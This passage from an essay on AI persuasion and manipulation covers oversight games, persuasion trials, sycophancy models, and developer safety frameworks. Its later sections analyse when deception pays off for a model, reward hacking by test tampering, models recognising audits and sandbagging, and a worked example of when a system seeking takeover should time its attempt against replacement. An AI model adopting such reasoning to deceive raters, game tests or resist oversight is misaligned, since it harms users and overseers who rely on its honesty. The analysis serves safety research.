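A lead in general ability therefore doesn't reliably predict a lead in deception. But the weaker side still did badly when the gap was large. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rate of a chain of checks, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of links, oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 9.4% in the escape game and 51.7% in Debate, where a judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time.

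These games were between models that the researchers had told to deceive. The games show how a lead in skill can matter, but not how large a lead any assistant has over a person.

### Many questioners, many thresholds

Early writers imagined one oracle with a few keepers, so a single threshold made some sense. It makes less sense for an assistant with a billion users, who vary in how well they can resist its influence.

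In an invented example, people's ratings for resisting manipulation follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. The table shows what an assistant at various ratings could do if it tried to manipulate everyone.

| Assistant's rating | Success rate with the average person | People it would manipulate more than half the time, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3% | 1.3 million |
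| 600 | 9% | 23 million |
| 800 | 24% | 159 million |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 million |
| 1,400 | 91% | 977 million |

At a rating of 600, the assistant is far below the average person and would look harmless in a test with 20 typical volunteers, but it could still regularly manipulate more people than live in many countries. At 1,400, it is far above average, but 23 million people would still resist it more often than not. There is therefore no single skill level at which regular success begins in a large population. The assistant starts out not knowing which people are vulnerable, but this offers little protection because training on user approval can teach a model to identify them.

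Using one number for how hard a person is to mislead is a simplification, since the cardiologist who is hard to mislead about chest pain may be easy to mislead about mortgages. Resistance also depends on what someone believes about the answerer. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had first said.

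People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought a chatbot's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Both groups talked to the same model with the same instructions, so the difference came from the questioners. This result runs against the early writings, in which knowing that the answers come from a machine puts the keeper on guard.

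### AI against expert persuaders

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first appeared in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to convince. They measured persuasion of any kind, honest or manipulative.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, to persuade by providing information.

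The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, who served as a baseline, and the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. There were also elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid research. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All except the ordinary workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

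Most of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
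| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI systems in their own experiment. By the same measure, the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0 points, so coaching seems to have closed about a third of the gap, although the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant. The highest estimated effect for any individual human in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, achieved by a coached debater, compared with the AI average of 13.9.

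The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge reduced the AI's advantage but didn't remove it.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. However, people may be much more careful with sums that matter to them.

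Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the human persuaders showed a lasting effect on donations.

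### More skill or more words?

An AI system in these experiments usually replied in under a second, and its replies averaged 294 words. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI that had to write messages of about the same length as the debaters', at about the same speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

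Message for message, then, the AI was about as persuasive as the best-prepared humans in the study, and its advantage came from volume. This resembles Vinge's faster mind more than his better one. The unrestricted AI's performance in a conversation can fairly be called superhuman, but the word is misleading if it suggests that the AI found arguments no human could have thought of.

The experiment also made it unusually hard for humans to match the AI's volume. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so debaters couldn't paste in paragraphs they had prepared either. A campaign office with a good library of prepared answers might do better. But an ordinary assistant isn't limited to 54 words every minute and a half, so its users face the full volume.

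Persuading people with a large volume of facts doesn't require a detailed model of the questioner either. In an earlier project, the AI Security Institute tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, with over 76,000 participants. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), packing answers with facts made the models more persuasive, while tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics did little. This fits the evidence that models can persuade people without planning theory of mind.

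Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

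The trials establish that AI can be more persuasive than experts in text, but not that it is better at manipulation. The researchers suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more people, and their data can't separate them. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Both are honest persuasion if the claims are true. The third possibility is that people treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. An AI that persuades people this way exploits a weakness in their judgement, as does one that relies on false claims they can't check.

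### Why the world doesn't look more persuaded

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI outperforms experts in studies but denies that this carries over to the real world. Tadepalli thinks AIs can beat people in debates but can't make them listen. Every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to these models, so Tadepalli argues that we should see the results if the models were superhuman persuaders.

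Simon also thinks that getting someone's attention is hard and that changing an established view is harder. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. Saving a quarter to about half of the cost would help a campaign, but it wouldn't transform an election if both sides could buy the same service.

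Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, divides persuasive ability into four tiers:

- the median human;
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales;
- the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions;
- superhuman ability, which means being meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects.

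In October, Linch placed current AI between the first two tiers overall, giving more weight to its apparently modest effects in the world than to the experiments. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), published in December, separates the two kinds of evidence. It places AI between professional and peak human level in the laboratory, and between the median human and the median professional outside it. One reason for the lower estimate is that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other white-collar work, whereas software engineers have adopted them very quickly.

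Some of the disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. Simon uses the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something different. Linch includes lying, building relationships, starting movements and even sycophancy. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also uses the word for both honest and manipulative influence, because it predicts that a system told to change someone's opinion will mix the two. An AI could easily be more persuasive than a champion debater in Simon's sense while still being less persuasive than a competent con artist in Linch's.

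Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users. Some of them posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, so this was manipulation on any definition. The experiment was unethical, as Linch acknowledges, but it shows that a 2024 model could do well among people who did not know they were in a study.

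The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of the institute's own studies, with over 80,000 participants. It mentions reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit more people, and of state-linked groups using it to create false identities and get jobs in Western companies. The institute cautions that such cases don't show how effective the influence is or why it works.

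The argument about attention is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon decide elections, but it is much less reassuring about oracles. A campaign has to interrupt people who would rather be doing something else, while someone who asks an assistant about chest pain is already listening and wants an answer. The Reddit users had likewise asked for replies. The attention argument does explain why an enormous ability to persuade might leave few visible traces in politics while affecting private decisions that nobody counts.

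The rapid fading of effects also matters less for an assistant that people consult every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that we don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Gausen (2025) reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that the institute's longer studies found people seeking more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A 14-minute debate would not reveal this kind of influence.

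Linch thinks a superhuman tier of persuasion would matter even though AI can already persuade many people. It could play a key part in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. Short of a takeover, it could lead people to false beliefs just when they need to make good decisions about AI, or lock in their preferences before they have thought them through. This fits the Elo picture. An assistant of modest skill can already persuade the least resistant people, but a planned catastrophe would probably require persuading the most resistant, such as those who audit the system. Linch's superhuman tier is therefore a plausible threshold for that kind of catastrophe, but a poor one for the first attempt or first regular success at persuasion.

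### When someone tells an AI to manipulate

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied manipulation more directly. They gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again.

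One version of the AI tried to help the participant. Another secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option. A third had the same kind of aim, along with a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

In the emotional decisions, participants moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful AI, 42.3% with the manipulative one, and 41.5% with the manipulative one that also had the tactics. In the financial decisions, both manipulative versions produced a harmful change in about 60% of cases. The paper gives two figures for the helpful AI, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below 60%.

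The extra tactics made almost no difference to these rates, so a hidden aim and a general ability to hold a conversation were apparently enough to manipulate people without specialist skill. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of participants described the simpler manipulative AI as helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That share rose to 28.9% when the AI had the list of tactics, so a more elaborate approach may have been easier to notice.

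Susceptibility varied here too. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful financial choices, for instance.

The participants had no real money or relationships at stake, which probably made them easier to sway. The study also had no human manipulators for comparison, so we can't know from it whether the AI was better at manipulating people than a dishonest salesperson. But at least in these conditions, a system available by early 2025 could regularly manipulate ordinary people when told to, and it hardly seems to matter whether it was more capable than they were overall.

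### A questioner who reasons perfectly

If an AI could manipulate only people who reason less well than it does, a perfect reasoner would be safe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain why some people become certain of outlandish things after long conversations with chatbots, such as an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

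The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance. The conversation has up to 100 rounds of four steps each.

1. She expresses an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
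2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each piece has a 60% chance of suggesting safety and a 40% chance of suggesting danger.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just expressed, and invents it if necessary.
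4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The chatbot is sycophantic in a fraction π of rounds and impartial in the rest. It does not aim to convince her of anything in particular. It only needs to judge which reply agrees with her latest remark, and a trained habit of agreeing could produce the same replies.

At first, she assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each report then multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in one direction or the other. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she needs 12 more reports of danger than of safety, because the required odds are 99 to 1 and 1.5^12 is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call reaching this false certainty a catastrophic delusional spiral. With an impartial chatbot, it happens only through bad luck, in fewer than 0.8% of conversations. In 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of π, the rate was significantly higher even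 when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds. The rate reached 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic, because it then confirmed whatever she happened to say first.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a chatbot always tries to agree with the user but can report only true facts, and it has two pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of suggesting that vaccines are dangerous. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her whenever at least one piece suggests danger, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%. An impartial chatbot would report danger only 40% of the time. If the user says that vaccines are safe, the chatbot can support her 84% of the time.

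With these numbers, the tipping point is at about 71%. While she thinks the chance that vaccines are dangerous is lower than that, the reports on average move her back towards the truth. Above 71%, she voices the false belief so often that the reports tend to strengthen it. If she starts at 50%, three more reports of danger than of safety are enough to take her past the tipping point, and all of those reports can be true.

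Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a warning. The informed user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this one was sycophantic (π), so she estimated π and the safety of vaccines together. The warning sharply cut the rate of spirals, to about 1.5% or less, but the rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for values of π between 0.1 and 0.5. When the chatbot was sycophantic more often than that, she tended to notice and stop trusting it.

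With an informed user, the chatbot restricted to true facts caused more spirals than the one that could invent facts. The researchers suspect that selected true facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones.

If a user starts at 50% and has the right model of her source, a standard result in probability theory limits the chance that a conversation brings her to 99% confidence in a falsehood to at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of bias she thought possible. That is very safe for one person, but among a billion people it still allows about ten million to become that confident in something false.

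"Manipulation" may not be the right word for the informed user's case. The chatbot exploits the first user's mistaken belief that it reports facts at random. The informed user doesn't make that mistake and is wrong through bad luck, which the chatbot's selection made more likely. Nobody, including the chatbot, could reason better than these two users. Its advantage is that it sees both pieces of evidence and chooses which one they hear.

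In the model, the chatbot is also her only source. A real user could read the study herself or ask a doctor, and that would limit its influence even if she reasoned much less well than the chatbot.

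## How AI developers define a dangerous level of manipulation

Because people differ so much in how easily they are manipulated, there is no natural point at which a model becomes dangerously good at manipulation, and AI companies have had to choose one. Several publish safety frameworks in which they define the levels of ability that would make a model dangerous and promise certain precautions once a model reaches them. The frameworks turn something like the threshold claim into rules that can delay a release.

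### Google DeepMind: severe harm through misuse

Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if this can reasonably be expected to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale." The company calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

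"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, which would still have swindlers and propagandists. A model doesn't have to outperform the best human persuaders to reach the dangerous level. If it only matched the skill of those swindlers and propagandists, it could still add severe harm by being much cheaper or reaching many more people.

Severe harm is closest to the third onset, catastrophic harm. The first attempt at manipulation doesn't count, and neither does regular success if the damage stays small. Google DeepMind also has a lower level for biological and similar weapons, which covers significant but not severe harm, but it has no such level for manipulation.

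The company aims to notice when a model is approaching the critical level. Once a model reaches it, the framework recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It doesn't recommend stronger, more costly security, because harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Before releasing the model, the company must add safeguards, such as monitoring conversations and suspending accounts. It must also write a safety case, an argument that the severe risks are now acceptably low. An internal body then decides whether to accept the safety case.

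When deciding whether to release a model, a company can consider other companies' models. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, releasing another adds less risk. The dangerous level might therefore restrain the first company to reach it much more than the second.

Google DeepMind defines a critical level as the minimum set of abilities a model must have to cause severe harm. If a model is below every critical level, the company considers its risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities required. The threshold claim rests on the same inference, which works only if those abilities are necessary for severe harm.

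The framework has a separate level for self-awareness, which a model reaches when it can discover and use details of its situation, and evade basic oversight, well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company must then reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model. The framework classes manipulation as misuse by people. It covers self-awareness in its part on models that go wrong by themselves, which is also the part that would mainly apply to a model that manipulated its operators for its own ends.

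### OpenAI: from a human scale to no scale

OpenAI once compared its models with humans more explicitly. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated each from low to critical. For persuasion, "medium" meant producing content about as effective as typical human writing. "High" meant matching someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and "critical" meant being able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated high after safeguards.

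These levels measured persuasion in general, whether honest or not. Medium and high were defined by comparison with human persuaders, while critical was defined by who could be persuaded. "Almost anyone" includes the suspicious keeper of the early writings, so the critical level required persuading nearly the most resistant people.

OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness partly with arguments from the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In its January 2025 system card for o3-mini, OpenAI reported that its recent models' arguments had an 80–90% chance of being judged more persuasive than a human's. It reserved the label "clear superhuman performance" for results above 95%.

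In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to three, excluding persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had reached medium risk for persuasion, and that OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk.

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including the Model Spec (its statement of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion could fail the last two tests, since people have always persuaded one another and the harm often builds up slowly.

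Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from the list of dangers it planned to research, and considered persuasion's inclusion one of the best features of the original framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe interpreted the change more mildly, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

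Moving persuasion into rules about behaviour has the advantage that a rule against manipulating users applies to weak models as well as strong ones. But the rule helps only if someone checks whether the model follows it. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update about ten days after the new framework, without testing it specifically for flattery. The old framework probably wouldn't have stopped the update either, because it rated how persuasive a model's content was, not how the assistant treated its users.

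### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic has two frameworks, and only one of them includes manipulation. Version 3.4 of its voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. In a summary from that month, Anthropic lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Reaching a threshold requires particular security and release precautions, but no level of persuasive skill triggers those precautions by itself.

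The second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is meant to satisfy regulators. Anthropic says the framework uses a system of tiers to assess harmful manipulation. When Anthropic introduced it in December 2025, the company listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. European rules are a likely reason for adding manipulation.

### The European code

Companies can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its section on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

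The code defines harmful manipulation as a risk from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is a large population or a few "high-stakes decision-makers". It places particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect. The threshold is harm on the scale of a society, regardless of how the model compares with human persuaders, though misleading one minister might be enough to cause such harm.

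The code leaves the exact level to each company. For manipulation, a company must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, though it may also consider the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far.

A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or hold back the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. These consequences are stronger than those companies usually commit to in their own frameworks, but each company still chooses the tiers and judges whether the risks are acceptable.

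The code's list of possible sources of risk closely resembles the first premise of the threshold claim. It includes a model's ability to manipulate, to plan over long periods, and to reason about itself and recognise a test. But none of these abilities is necessary under the code, which also lists a model's tendency to manipulate, the number of people using it and the vulnerability of its surroundings. A company could therefore find a serious risk in a model with modest abilities and a very large audience.

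One shortcut fits the threshold claim more closely. A company may treat a new model as no more dangerous than an older "safe reference model" if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on tests of the relevant capabilities. The two models must also have no known differences in tendencies that would materially increase the risk. But training can change how much a model flatters people without making it more capable, and a company that doesn't test for flattery may not know about the change.

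### Testing a model that has been told to manipulate

When Google DeepMind added its critical level for manipulation, a representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) mentioned new evaluations with human participants. The company published the method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026).

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study with three stages. The researchers first recruit people and measure their attitudes. They then randomly assign each person to no AI, a model under "explicit steering" or a model under "non-explicit steering". Finally, they measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on their beliefs, survey them and explain the study. Comparing the AI groups with the group without AI fits the framework's definition of additional harm.

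*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative cues in its messages, and efficacy, which is how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. This fits the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which giving a manipulative AI a list of tactics hardly changed how often it succeeded. A company that only searched transcripts for guilt trips and false deadlines could therefore misjudge how much influence its model had.

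Anthropic instead tests whether a model can run an influence campaign. Its evaluation, described in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, gives the model tools for operating on simulated social media. In one scenario, the model has to run a fake grassroots campaign to stop people from voting, while moderators and opponents try to stop it. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

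In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable on this test than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. These results compare the models with one another, not with a human propagandist. The November system card for Mythos 5.2 also covers malicious influence campaigns, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

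The simulated campaign is a good test of organisation and persistence, but no real voters take part. The DeepMind study involves real people, but they talk to a model rather than encountering a whole campaign. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Anthropic also tests whether the normal version of a model refuses to help with such campaigns, and found that Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about influence operations. These tests measure the model's willingness to help a manipulator, not its skill at manipulation or its tendency to manipulate the person it is talking to.

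### Testing what a model does unasked

The "non-explicit steering" condition in the DeepMind study comes closer to testing unprompted manipulation, but it still assigns the model a side. The man asking about his brother-in-law's restaurant hasn't asked anyone to steer him, and the assistant may have no instruction to do so. To test cases like his, a company would have to give a normal model ordinary requests, without assigning it a side, and check whether its answers exploited people's judgement.

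It would also need to judge those answers by something other than users' satisfaction. European Commission guidance in the code suggests user feedback as one way to monitor a model after release, but people rarely complain about being flattered.

Developers study unprompted behaviour in automated audits, but models increasingly recognise these as tests. cheema quotes Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Yet recognising a test often seemed to affect how Mythos 5.2 behaved in its audits. This is somewhat less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that runs an effective influence campaign has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test. A model might still hide its ability by deliberately performing badly.

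According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, companies that signed the European code have discussed how to create realistic manipulation tests for chatbots, other companies' apps and AI agents. Realism would help because it would bring the tests closer to ordinary use and make them harder to recognise as tests.

### How well the levels fit the danger

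Safety frameworks focus on people who use a model to manipulate others. A threshold based on the model's ability makes sense for this danger. If even a helpful-only version can't run an influence campaign, the version on sale probably won't help a criminal much.

The reasoning is weaker when the model manipulates its own user. If training has taught an assistant to flatter people with chest pain, the company has no criminal's account to suspend. Checking users' identities and blocking attempts to get around the model's refusals wouldn't help these people either. Google DeepMind's criterion mentions only what a model can do, so it might cover this case, but Google DeepMind lists it under misuse, and many of the suggested safeguards assume a malicious user. The European code could cover the flattery as a tendency to manipulate, although a company might argue that a habit nobody planned isn't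 "strategic".

A small average effect can also be misleading, because it can include large effects on a few people. If a model changes the opinions of 2% of people by 40 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is only 0.8 points. Suppose a trial compares 1,000 people who talk to the model with 1,000 who don't, and the ordinary change in a person's opinion between the two surveys has a standard deviation of 15 points. The trial would find a statistically significant average effect only about one time in five. If the model had moved everyone by 3 points, the trial would almost always detect it.

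Researchers can learn more from the same data if they count large changes instead of averaging all of them. In this example, about 14 people in the group that used the model would move at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with about four in the other group. Better still, researchers could recruit more people from groups they expect to be vulnerable. The European Commission's code suggests gathering information about a model's effects on such groups, but doesn't require companies to set a separate tier for them.

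A developer could reply that these frameworks cover only the worst dangers, and that product teams deal with flattery. Google DeepMind states that its framework complements other safety practices. This division is reasonable if the product teams have tests and the authority to stop a release. But a model below the critical level has only passed a test for severe harm, mostly from misuse. People shouldn't take that as evidence that the model doesn't manipulate its users.

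## Could the threshold be crossed suddenly?

Safety frameworks depend on advance warning of danger. A company that tests each new model can add safeguards as its models approach a dangerous level, but only if the danger grows slowly enough to show up in the tests. If the danger appears between two tests, the first test's results will look reassuring.

A danger can grow suddenly even if the abilities behind it grow smoothly. Deception could start to benefit a system, or a long plan could start to work because the system has gained the last ability the plan requires. A system could also stop hiding its aims, or people could start using the same model in a new way.

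### When deception begins to pay

Jacob Steinhardt gave a simple example in 2023. Raters score a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody notices gets 6.5, and a deceptive answer that the rater catches gets 1. If p is the chance of escaping notice, deception earns an average of

6.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p.

This is more than 6 only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Raising a model's chance of getting away with deception from 90% to 92% therefore changes its better option from honesty to deception.

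On the Elo scale, a success rate of 10/11 corresponds to a lead of 400 points. By the time deception is worthwhile, the model is therefore far better at deceiving than the rater is at catching it. This threshold is relative to the rater's skill, and it gives the threshold claim some support. Steinhardt suggested that models might not deceive people openly until they were already very good at it.

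He meant what he called stark deception, which nobody could mistake for an error or general agreeableness, such as creating fake accounts on a web forum to back up a false answer. Flattery doesn't count as stark deception, and raters seldom penalize it as they would a fabricated source, so a much less skilled system can be rewarded for it.

Training can produce this switch through selection, even if the model calculates nothing, but the switch is slow just above the threshold. At a 92% success rate, deception averages 6.06, an advantage of 0.06. Under the simple training rule that made flattery spread, deception would take about 77 rounds to grow from 1% of answers to half.

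Steinhardt also gave a reason to expect a smoother change. A model's chance of success varies from question to question, so it would at first deceive people only on questions where that chance is above 91%. Suppose its lead over the rater follows a bell curve across questions, with a standard deviation of 200 Elo points. The model would then deceive people on 2% of questions when its average lead is 0, 16% when it is 200, 50% when it is 400 and 84% when it is 600. If its lead were the same on every question, the share would jump from 0% to 100% at a lead of 400.

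The threshold also depends on the scores. If a question is so hard that an honest attempt averages only 3, deception scores higher on average when it succeeds more than 4/11 of the time, or 36%. If developers lower the score for detected deception from 1 to −49, deception must succeed more than 99.1% of the time to score higher. The harsher penalty delays the first regular success, but deception is then harder to spot once it starts. Raters catch one deceptive answer in 111 at the new threshold, compared with one in 11 at the original.

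Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed a similar switch in two small models that were learning to solve programming problems. They gave the models a way to tamper with the tests that scored their programs. The models tried this immediately, mostly failed, and turned to solving the problems honestly. But they solved few of the harder problems, and after about 25 training steps they went back to tampering, this time successfully. On easier problems, one of the two models stayed honest. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards training, both models returned to tampering sooner. The switch therefore depended on how much reward the models got from honest solutions, as well as on how good they were at cheating.

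### When every step has to work

A plan that needs many things to go right can start working suddenly. The table shows what happens to a 20-step plan that fails if any step fails, assuming the steps succeed or fail independently.

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of successful steps | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

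Between the first row and the last, the share of steps that succeed rises by a tenth, while the share of plans completed rises almost sevenfold.

The same thing happens when a plan requires several abilities. Suppose an oracle can shape a government's decisions only if it understands the officials, keeps its answers consistent and avoids notice. It manages each of the first two 99% of the time but avoids notice only 1% of the time, so the plan works about 1% of the time. If it learns to avoid notice 90% of the time, the plan works about 88% of the time. An observer might think the oracle had suddenly learned to manipulate governments, when it had improved at only one of the three skills.

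Real plans allow some recovery from mistakes. If the oracle can retry each failed step once, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the 20-step plan's chance of success rises from 12% to 82% without any gain in skill. But an official who has noticed one odd answer may not give the oracle a second chance, so how much retries help depends on how alert people are.

This calculation applies mainly to planned catastrophes. Flattering a man about his heartburn takes one step.

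### The treacherous turn

Bostrom warned that a system might behave well only while it is weak, a scenario known as the "treacherous turn". The change is in behaviour rather than in ability. If a weak system openly pursued aims that conflicted with people's, they would shut it down or retrain it, so the system hides those aims until it judges itself strong enough to succeed. Until then, its record looks the same as a well-meaning system's.

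The argument assumes a lot about the system. It must have an aim that extends beyond its current answer, and it must know that people can change or stop it. Arbital adds that the system must understand enough psychology to realise that people would intervene if they learned how it planned to behave later. It must also keep up the good behaviour, even in situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and be able to estimate its own strength.

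Most of the abilities in the threshold claim therefore seem necessary for a treacherous turn. Selection during training can't replace foresight here, because no system has ever earned a reward for a takeover.

A system wouldn't necessarily have to be superhuman to turn against people, though, because its decision would depend on how strong it believes it is. A system that overestimated itself would turn too early and probably fail. Current models are poor at predicting their own behaviour in many situations, and if they are equally poor at judging their chances against people, early failures are fairly likely.

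The timing also depends on the risk that the system will be replaced while it waits. In an invented example, a system cares only about taking over and can try only once. Its chance of success starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points a year. If there is a 5% chance each year that developers will replace it, it does best to wait until success is certain, because even at 90%, waiting another year gives it a 0.95 × 100% = 95% chance. If the yearly chance of replacement is 25%, it gains nothing by waiting once its chance of success reaches 30%, because 0.75 × 40% is also 30%.

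Replacing models often might therefore provoke earlier and weaker attempts, most of which would fail and be noticed. This assumes that the replacement has different aims. If developers train each model in much the same way as the last, a system might expect its successor to have the same aims and leave the attempt to it.

### When people use the same model differently

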